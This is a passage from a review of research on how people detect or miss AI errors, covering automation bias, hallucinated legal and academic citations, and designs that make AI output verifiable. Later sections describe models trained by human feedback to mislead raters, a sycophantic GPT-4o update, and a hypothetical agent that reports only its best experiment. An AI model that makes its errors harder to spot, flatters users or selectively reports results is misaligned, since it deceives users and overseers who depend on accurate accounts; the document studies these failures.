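When the proposed score was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 points if the score was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labeled as the AI's. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The raw difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or 14%. When the proposed score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

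A teacher who left the harsh score of 5 unchanged would have been three points too low. On average, teachers were off by about half that, whether the score was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague, even though they had the answer in a list in front of them. Some may have had their own idea of a fair score. But most of the shortfall also appeared with the colleague label, and the AI label added a fraction of a point.

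It isn't clear why the label mattered only for harsh scores. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to how capable and responsible teachers thought the algorithm was, perhaps because they took strictness as a sign of competence. Yet Megalokonomou says that teachers rated AI as less competent than a colleague, in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The two findings are hard to reconcile. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a score, so some may have been justifying their choice. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers who deferred most to harsh AI scores were younger, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology.

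### Reasoning problems and film trivia

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people in total worked on problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people say 10p, which would bring the total to £1.20. Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o on each problem. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

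In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to an AI consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without access solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access solved 71.0% of the problems the AI got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. They were also more confident than people without access (77% against 65%), although half of the AI's answers were wrong.

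The 80% figure overstates how often the AI misled people, because many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes people who had access to the AI and never consulted it. If the AI's wrong answers affected only those who did consult it, they lowered that group's accuracy by about 27 points.

The third experiment tested whether people would reject more wrong answers if they had a reason to. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the AI, this group rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed more of its right answers, 92% against 88%. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was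 about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the control group. This suggests they were better at judging the AI's answers rather than just more suspicious of them.

People given money and feedback still followed 58% of the AI's wrong answers. Wrong advice also did them no less harm than it did the control group. Everyone in this experiment answered one problem without AI, and the money and feedback raised accuracy on it from 42% to 64%. Accuracy on problems where the AI was wrong rose from 31% to 46%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and 19 in the group given money and feedback, though one unaided problem per person is a rough baseline. Shaw and Nave always combined money with feedback, so we can't separate the effects of the two. Much of the effect may have come from the feedback, which showed people how often the AI was wrong.

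The people in that experiment had to give an answer, but in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. In most of the experiments people could choose whether to see the model's answer, but in the last one it always appeared.

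The "paid" rows below are for groups that gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
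| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid half of the third experiment, people answered 40% of questions wrongly without AI and 87% with it. In the paid half, these averages imply that a participant lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. Since the groups with access gave far fewer correct answers, some people must have dropped an answer they would have got right, rather than using the AI only for questions they couldn't answer.

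The second experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when nothing was at stake. This high confidence helps explain why so few people declined to answer. Under the payment rule, participants earned more on average by answering whenever they were more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI had an average confidence of about 74, so answering usually made sense by their own estimate, but that estimate was too high.

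### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

Whether participants were sensible to follow the advice depends on how accurate they had reason to expect it to be. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because it was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and people who use chatbots for simple factual questions have reason to expect a right answer. Three newer models that the researchers tried in July 2026 often got these film questions right, though all three failed on the hardest.

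Suppose a user answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, one of them must be right.

- The AI is right and the user wrong on 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% of questions.
- The user is right and the AI wrong on 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5% of questions.

When the AI and the user disagree, the AI is right 89% of the time (28.5/32), so a user who can't check further should always accept its answer. An experimenter who looked only at the questions the AI got wrong would find that this user accepted every error. If the AI were right on only half of all questions, it would be right in just 30% of the disagreements, and the user should keep their own answer.

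Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", but add that it is "not inherently irrational". Their first experiment supports this. People with access to the AI solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% for people without it, even though half of the AI's answers were wrong. If right and wrong AI answers continued to raise and lower accuracy by the same amounts, access would reduce overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 64% of the time.

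The objection applies more strongly to some of these experiments than others, depending on how often the advice was wrong and what other information people had.

| Experiment | How often the machine failed | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 12% of events | Gauges and a map that participants knew to be accurate |
| Qazi and colleagues | Half of the cases, in one group | Medical knowledge and reference sources |
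| Goulas and colleagues | The only score shown | A list marking each answer right or wrong |
| Shaw and Nave | Half of the problems | Simple arithmetic |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly every question | Memory of the film |

This objection is strongest against the film questions. Nobody can work out the colour of a uniform, so a person who has forgotten it has little choice but to trust the AI or decline. The objection is weaker for the simulator. Students who missed a gauge that the aid didn't mention may have been dividing their attention sensibly. But a wrong instruction named the gauge or map point to look at, and a glance would have shown that nothing was happening there. Students followed about two-thirds of those instructions. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine broke a rule they themselves endorsed.

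The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study did not have to guess how reliable the AI was, because the score was on the list. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who received money and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers as the control group. The control group probably accepted some errors it could have detected, although the feedback also helped the other group judge when to be suspicious.

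People accept errors they could catch, and reasonable trust can't fully explain this. We don't know how often it happens with an AI that is wrong 3% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues say they have not tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree. Users of such an AI would see fewer errors but might well catch a smaller share of them, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare.

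A wrong answer does the same damage whether the person who accepted it was careless or sensibly trusting, but the reason they accepted it matters for preventing further errors. Telling people to be careful won't help a user who was already weighing the odds correctly. That user needs a better estimate of how often the AI is wrong on the task, or an easier way to check its answers.

### Rejecting advice that was right

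People usually give too little weight to advice from other people. Research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that they typically move only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice, even though moving further would make them more accurate. Some people also underweight advice from AI.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. An AI based on GPT-4 gave its verdict on each example and was right 80% of the time. The table shows results for the version that displayed the verdict without an explanation. Only two answers were possible, so anyone who rejected a wrong verdict was right.

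| | Tutors | Online panel |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong verdicts rejected (d) | 34% | 24.5% |
| Correct verdicts rejected (f) | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct verdicts. Their d′, calculated here from the group averages, was almost the same as the panel's, so they were more sceptical but no better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. Both groups would have scored higher by accepting every verdict. At these rates, the tutors' scepticism would raise their score only if the AI were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

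The tutors may not have had much of an advantage to begin with, although Chen and colleagues call the result a paradox of expertise. Their average age was 22, and without AI they did no better than the panel. Their training may have made them more confident without making them measurably better at the task. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people with more confidence in their own ability also reported more critical thinking about AI output, but the tutors' results suggest that confident people can still judge that output poorly.

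Even experts can fail to benefit from an AI that is more accurate than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI's estimates were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history did. The algorithm dates from 2019, so radiologists may treat today's systems differently.

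The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's figures, so they weren't ignoring it. Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own. The first, *automation neglect*, is giving the AI too little weight. On its own this would only make the AI less useful, because a radiologist who moves part of the way towards good information still gains from it.

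The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, though both came from the same X-ray. This can make a diagnosis worse. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that a shadow on the X-ray multiplies those odds by nine. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability at 50%. An AI estimate of 50% based on the same shadow adds no new information, but a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence will multiply the odds by nine again and arrive at 90%.

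In the experiment, AI assistance improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. It also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's output with their own judgment properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist working without the AI or to the AI alone.

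## Which errors get through, and what they affect

Whether someone catches an error also depends on the kind of error. The tenant's lease summary could go wrong in at least five ways, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to notice.

| Kind of error | Example | Checks that usually miss it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fault | The rent is £900 in one line and £1,900 in another | A spot check of other lines | Reading the whole page attentively |
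| False but checkable fact | Either side may give three months' notice | Reading for plausibility, judging by polish, asking the same model again | Opening the lease at the notice clause |
| Omission | Nothing about the tenant's duty to repaint before leaving | Reading for plausibility, following citations, looking up a few sentences | Going through the lease, or a list of what leases usually contain |
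| Wrong assumption | A note on deposits gives the English rules, but the flat is in Scotland | Following citations, asking another model the same question | Asking what the answer takes for granted |
| Wrong question | The page explains correctly how to end the lease, but the tenant only wants to sublet for a summer | Any check of whether its sentences are true | Going back to what the tenant wants to do |

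Readers can see some faults in the text itself, and running code exposes others, such as a crash. An omission leaves no sentence to look up. A summary's citations lead only to what it already mentions, and the treasurer's program showed no sign of a fault when it ran, even though it skipped five donations.

An answer based on a wrong assumption can pass several checks, and every sentence in it may be true. If someone in Scotland asks about the rules on deposits without saying where they live, a model may give the English rules. Official websites will confirm those rules, and a second model given the same question may well give them too.

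Which errors get through depends on the reader. A property lawyer might miss a wrong figure but notice at once that a summary has no repairs clause. Blind spreadsheet users missed visual faults that a sighted colleague would probably have seen immediately.

Legal work has a similar range of errors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes what catches each kind. A free lookup tool shows whether a cited case exists, but someone has to read the case carefully to tell whether it supports the point. A citator, an index of how later courts have treated each case, shows whether the case has lost its force. If a brief concedes a point it didn't need to, or drops a strong argument from an earlier filing, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes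 made both of these mistakes.

People can also correct an easy error but leave a harder one in place. In January, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case about legal fees, complained that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The opposing lawyer admitted using an AI tool without checking its citations and filed a corrected brief the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

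### Errors that professionals passed on

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving AI-generated falsehoods. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks says more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

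Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. This material is usually a fake citation, but it can also be a false quotation or a misdescribed case. An opponent's accusation isn't enough for a case to be included, though Charlotin includes some decisions where AI use remained unconfirmed.

In the best-known entry, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Getting caught does not always stop lawyers from doing it again. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who cited an invented precedent,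 promised not to repeat the mistake, and then repeated it.

Academic reviewers also miss invented references, even when they are AI researchers. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, examined 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists the invented citations, which *HALLMARK* (2026) traces to 53 papers, or 1.1% of those examined. Each paper had at least three reviewers, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that NeurIPS authors and reviewers are experts in the systems that produce such citations.

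Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found more at language technology conferences. At EMNLP, one of the largest, the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 0.37% in 2024 to 3.7% (154 of 4,167) in 2025. The true share is probably higher, because the team looked only at references that mentioned certain conferences or preprint sites. Most of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references among dozens of good ones, so a reviewer who checked a few at random would probably miss them.

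Consultants and writers have passed on errors in work about AI itself. Hale (2026) reported for TechRadar in June that a study of AI by the consultancy KPMG contained many hallucinations. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions invented or misattributed quotes in a book about how AI reshapes reality, and a reporter on AI who lost a job over invented quotes. People who know that AI makes things up evidently don't always check a particular quotation. Axios also cites research in which service workers skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

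### Why the cases don't give an error rate

A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, a court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. Nobody knows how many false citations never reach the database, or how many filings people prepared with AI, so the 2,334 cases can't be converted into an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That may be right, but the database would contain the same 2,334 cases if courts had overlooked ten times that number.

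Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classes 64% of a UK collection as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms. Lee warns that these figures do not establish which group makes errors more often. People without lawyers may use AI more, or judges may look up their citations more often. The collection also includes suspected and disputed incidents.

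Invented citations dominate these collections partly because they are easy to confirm. An opponent can find out in minutes whether a case exists. Proving that a brief left out its best argument takes a lawyer's judgement, and the court may never hear of the omission. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) studies citations for a similar reason: technical statements in papers are harder to assess.

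For invented references, researchers can estimate an error rate by checking every reference in a collection. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 million references in scientific papers with large databases of publications. The share that matched nothing, because of misprints or gaps in the databases, was stable until late 2022. The team attributes the rise since then to language models. By August 2025, the rise amounted to 0.39% of references on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which carries social science and law. The team projects about 147,000 invented references for 2025 across four collections.

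These percentages cover all references, including those that people found without AI, so they don't measure the error rate of AI-written references. The method could also undercount invented references. It accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented reference that enough authors have copied would pass. In a survey in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in citation entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly.

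Zhao and colleagues also measured detection outside the laboratory, which few studies do. They tracked 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from preprint to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references survived. Authors, reviewers and editors removed only about 15%, some perhaps for other reasons, such as shortening the text. If experts miss this many errors that a search would expose, they probably miss at least as many that are harder to find. But reviewers see their job as judging the research, and may check its claims more carefully than its references.

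Automated checks find many more but raise false alarms. In the study by Sakai and colleagues, software flagged 2,950 papers, and people confirmed an invented reference in 295 of them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which covers computing education research, found that only 30 of 464 suspicious references were verifiably invented. One had a real title and venue, but every listed author was wrong. Sixteen researchers spent about a month checking the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software had flagged, and judged 739 invalid.

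### Fewer errors, but a larger share missed

Charlotin's database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline.

Part of the latest drop may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May, but the current figures imply about 1,400 from before April and another 435 from April to June. If those 435 were spread evenly, the total by mid-May would be about 1,630, so Charlotin probably added well over a hundred of these cases after 17 May. The decline from the first quarter to the third is less likely to disappear, because Charlotin has had some time to find missing cases from that period.

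Fortune (2026) reports that the share of biomedical papers containing an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Papers take months to appear, so those from early 2026 probably reflect older models. The rise may also reflect more authors using AI.

A fall in invented citations shows little about other errors. A model that searches a legal database will cite real cases, and its remaining mistakes will be about what those cases say and whether they help the client. These mistakes are harder to notice, so people may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. In the illustrative numbers below, the error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the detection rate falls from 50% to 20%.

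| Per 1,000 outputs, all checked | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 50 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 50 | 16 |
| Share of errors missed | 50% | 80% |
| Checks needed to catch one error | 20 | 250 |

The newer model is better, since 16 errors get through instead of 50. But its users catch only 4 errors instead of 50, so its error rate will seem to have fallen more than twelvefold when it actually fell fivefold. If they use it more than about three times as often, they will accept more errors in total than before.

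Checking also becomes harder to justify. At ten minutes per check, catching one error took a little over three hours with the older model and takes almost 42 hours with the newer one. A user who stops checking the newer model's outputs lets through 20 errors per 1,000 instead of 16, which may be acceptable for dinner recipes but not for court filings.

The detection rate can fall this far even if the user checks as carefully as before. For example, a user who catches 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones catches 50% overall if half of the older model's errors are obvious. If better training removes mostly obvious errors, so that only one in eight of the newer model's errors is obvious, the same user catches 0.125 × 90% + 0.875 × 10%, or 20%.

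#### The rare-target effect

People can miss even more of what they are looking for simply because it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom found a tool gave up searching sooner, although the tools were no harder to see.

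Unlike these participants, someone reading an AI's answer may not be looking for errors and doesn't know what one would look like. Both differences could make rare errors even easier to miss, though a reader who knows the subject may notice a false statement without searching for it.

Experiments with AI answers provide only indirect evidence about how well people catch errors when errors are rare. Irons and colleagues, like Shaw and Nave, planted errors at a single high rate, so their results can't show the effect of rarity. Zhou and colleagues found that language models catch fewer errors in the work of stronger models, which fits the idea that the remaining errors are harder to catch, but they didn't test human checkers. Researchers could test the effect directly by planting the same ten wrong answers among 20 answers for one group of readers and among 500 for another, then comparing how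 many each group caught. The second group would have to read for much longer, so the researchers would need to separate the effect of rarity from that of fatigue.

### When approval stands in for correctness

Errors that users miss also distort what developers learn from user feedback. A thumbs-up means that an answer looked right to the user, so a wrong answer that nobody questions counts as a success. Deployers who rely on this feedback, as many of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed did, can therefore choose the worse of two systems.

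Suppose users reject 10% of the correct answers from each of two AI systems. System A is wrong 10% of the time, and users notice half of its errors. System B is wrong 12% of the time, but its errors are more convincing, so users notice only a fifth of them.

| Per 1,000 answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 810 | 792 |
| Wrong and approved | 50 | 96 |
| Approval rate | 86.0% | 88.8% |

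System B gets more approval even though it makes more mistakes and nearly twice as many of them get through. Collecting more ratings would only increase confidence in the wrong choice, because every batch has the same bias.

Training can build this bias into a model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce answers that would score well. The model's scores can rise because it is right more often or because its errors are harder to notice, and the ratings don't show which.

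Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that training can make a model's errors harder for people to detect without anyone intending it. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge each result. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some answers supported a wrong conclusion with selected or invented evidence. Some programs were harder to read, or passed the raters' tests but failed on other inputs.

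The models were small by today's standards, and the raters had little time. They would probably have caught more errors with more time, but most users don't spend long checking either.

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The episode concerned flattery more than factual error, and it can't show how much the ratings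 contributed because the update included several changes at once.

People voting on answers with web sources showed a similar weakness, rewarding irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Developers can partly avoid this problem by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. Summaries, advice and research reports can rarely be checked this way, so training models to write them still depends partly on the judgement of a person or another model.

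Research reports are hard to check because readers usually see only the author's account of the experiments. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to find a cheaper way to train a model. The agent runs 20 experiments, which save 3% on average, but its write-up mentions only the one that saved 20%.

Nobody has an established figure to compare the 20% with, so the manager would have to examine the experiments or rerun some of them to discover that the write-up is exaggerated. If the manager instead rates the write-up by how convincing it is, and that rating is used in training, the next model may learn to exaggerate its results too.

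## Designing outputs that people can check

The manager with the exaggerated research report would probably have spotted the problem in seconds if the report had included a table of all 20 experiments. The table would have made the check easier, even for a manager who knew no more about training models. Designers who want people to catch more errors try to make checking easier (lower c) or more effective (raise d) without leading people to reject more correct outputs (which would raise f).

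In the price list example, a 10-minute check that catches 60% of mistakes saves more time than it takes, on average, when more than about 3.5% of lists are wrong. If a better layout cut the check to two minutes and it still caught 60%, that threshold would fall to 0.7%. But a quicker check may also catch less. When 5% of lists are wrong, the 10-minute check prevents an average loss of 14.4 minutes per list, a net gain of 4.4 minutes. A two-minute check that catches only 20% of mistakes prevents a loss of 4.8 minutes, a net gain of 2.8, so the user would be worse off despite spending eight minutes less on each list.

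### Explanations that people can verify

In most experiments, explanations did not help people judge AI advice as much as researchers had hoped. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer.

If an AI says only that a maze has a way through, people have to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI also draws its route, they only have to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A route that does cross a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through. For some questions, one route isn't enough. Fok and Weld predict that to check which of three exits is nearest, people would need to see the shortest route to each.

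Many explanations instead describe what influenced the AI. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights the text that swayed it. The review opens with praise for the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible, so people have to read all of it to check the answer. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source is enough to check the answer.

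Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld could already see the published results when they sorted the studies, and this may have influenced the sorting, which takes judgement. For instance, they count written arguments as verifiable for trivia questions but not for logic problems.

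Experiments that vary how much effort checking takes are stronger evidence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people in total. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and its accuracy was usually 80%. The researchers treat overreliance as a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They therefore expected a drawn route to help most in mazes that are hard to solve unaided.

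In the first study, with 340 people, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when shown the route in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. The route made no clear difference at 10 by 10, where people could easily solve the maze themselves, or at 25 by 25, where the researchers had expected a benefit. Overall accuracy also rose in the largest mazes, so people weren't simply rejecting more exits, right or wrong.

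The form of the explanation mattered too. Directions in words ("left, up, right") contain the same information as a drawn line, but people who got them accepted about as many wrong exits as people who got no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, much as money and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

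Mazes are a favourable case because the researchers drew every wrong route through a wall, a fault anyone can recognise without training. A chatbot, by contrast, can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. The blue line also has limited practical use, because software that could mark the faulty step in a real answer could usually withhold the answer instead.

### Passages, coloured quotations and warnings

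Three studies from 2026 test designs closer to ordinary AI use. One is the experiment in which Irons and colleagues gave people either three passages, a model's explanation or the full article. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people sort images of fictional tissue samples with help from a simulated AI, and warned some participants that the AI could be wrong. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave creative professionals an assistant that coloured its quotations by how closely they matched the source.

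In the table, the first figure is for the new design and the second for the comparison. The rates are calculated from group averages.

| Design | Compared with | People | Wrong outputs rejected (d) | Correct outputs rejected (f) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passages | Full article | 108 | 81%, 74% | 16%, 9% | 33 s, 46 s per answer |
| Model's explanation | Full article | 108 | 41%, 74% | 2%, 9% | 25 s, 46 s per answer |
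| "20% wrong" notice | No notice | 123 | 87%, 71% | 2%, 1% | – |
| General warning, first test | No warning | 198 | 83%, 70% | 1–2% in both | About 14 min in all |
| General warning, second test | No warning | 165 | 68%, 65% | 1% in both | About 13 min in all |
| Coloured quotations | Numbered citations | 26 | Not measured | Not measured | 20 min per task in both |

The times for passages and explanations include only correct judgements. If incorrect judgements took equally long, checking 100 answers would take about 76 minutes with the full article, 55 with passages and 42 with explanations. If 30 of those answers were wrong, people would catch about 22, 24 and 12 of them, respectively. Passages therefore saved time without reducing the number of errors caught, while explanations saved more time but led people to catch only about half as many errors as with the full article.

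Irons and colleagues chose passages with ordinary search software, which picked the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the AI's answer and the question. They generated the explanations by telling a language model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. Their result is therefore about explanations that recommend a verdict. They suggest testing explanations that give the case for and against.

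Participants shown passages also rejected correct answers, which is a bigger problem when errors are rare. If 30 of 1,000 answers were wrong, they would reject about 24 wrong answers and 155 correct ones. They couldn't open the full article when they were unsure. An interface that offered both passages and the article would probably avoid many of these false alarms, especially for answers that draw on several parts of a text, such as a list of threats to an animal. On such answers, participants with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation, and slightly but not significantly more accurate than those with passages.

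#### Links to exact quotations

The assistant in the study by Xu, Zhao and colleagues quoted from 162 documents about climate storytelling. Software compared each quotation with its source and underlined close matches in green, partial ones in yellow and poor ones in red. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the document at the right place. All 26 participants also used a version that had numbered citations but left the quotations as ordinary text.

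Participants hovered over citations an average of 21 times in the coloured version and 3.5 times in the plain version, but the coloured version also had many more things to hover over. Of its 555 hovers, 525 were on the coloured underlines and 30 were on the numbered citations, compared with about 90 on numbered citations in the plain version. Participants opened sources an average of 2.6 times in the coloured version and 1.8 times in the plain version, a difference that could be due to chance.

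The colours directed participants' attention to wrong quotations. Participants hovered over each yellow or red quotation about 3.2 times and each green one 0.9 times. The researchers examined all 84 yellow and red quotations and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the assistant had made up and 36 that it had attributed to the wrong source. They didn't examine the green ones, so we don't know how many errors the software missed. They also didn't measure whether participants kept wrong quotations out of their scripts.

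Participants trusted the coloured version more (5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.6), although both versions used the same model and settings. Some extra trust makes sense if the colours help people avoid bad quotations. But a green line shows only that the words are in the source. The next sentence of the source might contradict them, or the quotation might not support the point it accompanies.

#### Warnings about AI error

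Vicente and Matute's participants had to decide whether each sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. The AI was wrong on one sample in six, always on samples with the same 60:40 or 40:60 mix. In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong followed less of its bad advice than students who read nothing about its accuracy, though the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. A third group, who read that 80% were correct, fell in between. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error over accuracy, but the group told "20% wrong" and the group told "80% correct" did not differ significantly.

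The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. It raised detection by about 13 percentage points in one and by 3 in the other, which was not significant. Since the wording was the same, the true effect probably lies between the two. False alarms stayed low throughout, so the warnings didn't make people reject good advice.

The last experiment also included 78 people who worked without AI. They misclassified 4% of the samples on which the AI was always wrong, while people who had AI and a warning misclassified 32% of them. Across all the samples on which the other groups had AI help, people without AI were wrong about 3% of the time, and both AI groups were wrong a little over 6% of the time. For this task, leaving out the AI would have helped far more than the warning did.

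These participants could also check the AI's advice by looking at the sample in front of them. Even with a warning on the lease summary, the tenant would still have to read all forty pages to check it. This may be why some people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues wanted to be told how to check.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Some designs, called *cognitive forcing functions*, require people to do something before they can accept an answer. Similar measures in medicine and aviation include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs such as making people wait for the AI's advice or give their own answer first. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance, but people also followed less of the AI's correct advice. The required verification button in Liao and Sundar's experiment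 may have had the same side effect, but the experiment couldn't measure it because every answer was false.

Users who answer before seeing the AI's output also keep it from influencing their answer, as with the treasurer's £30. But this works only for people who can produce their own answer, so it doesn't help the tenant, who can't summarise a lease they haven't read.

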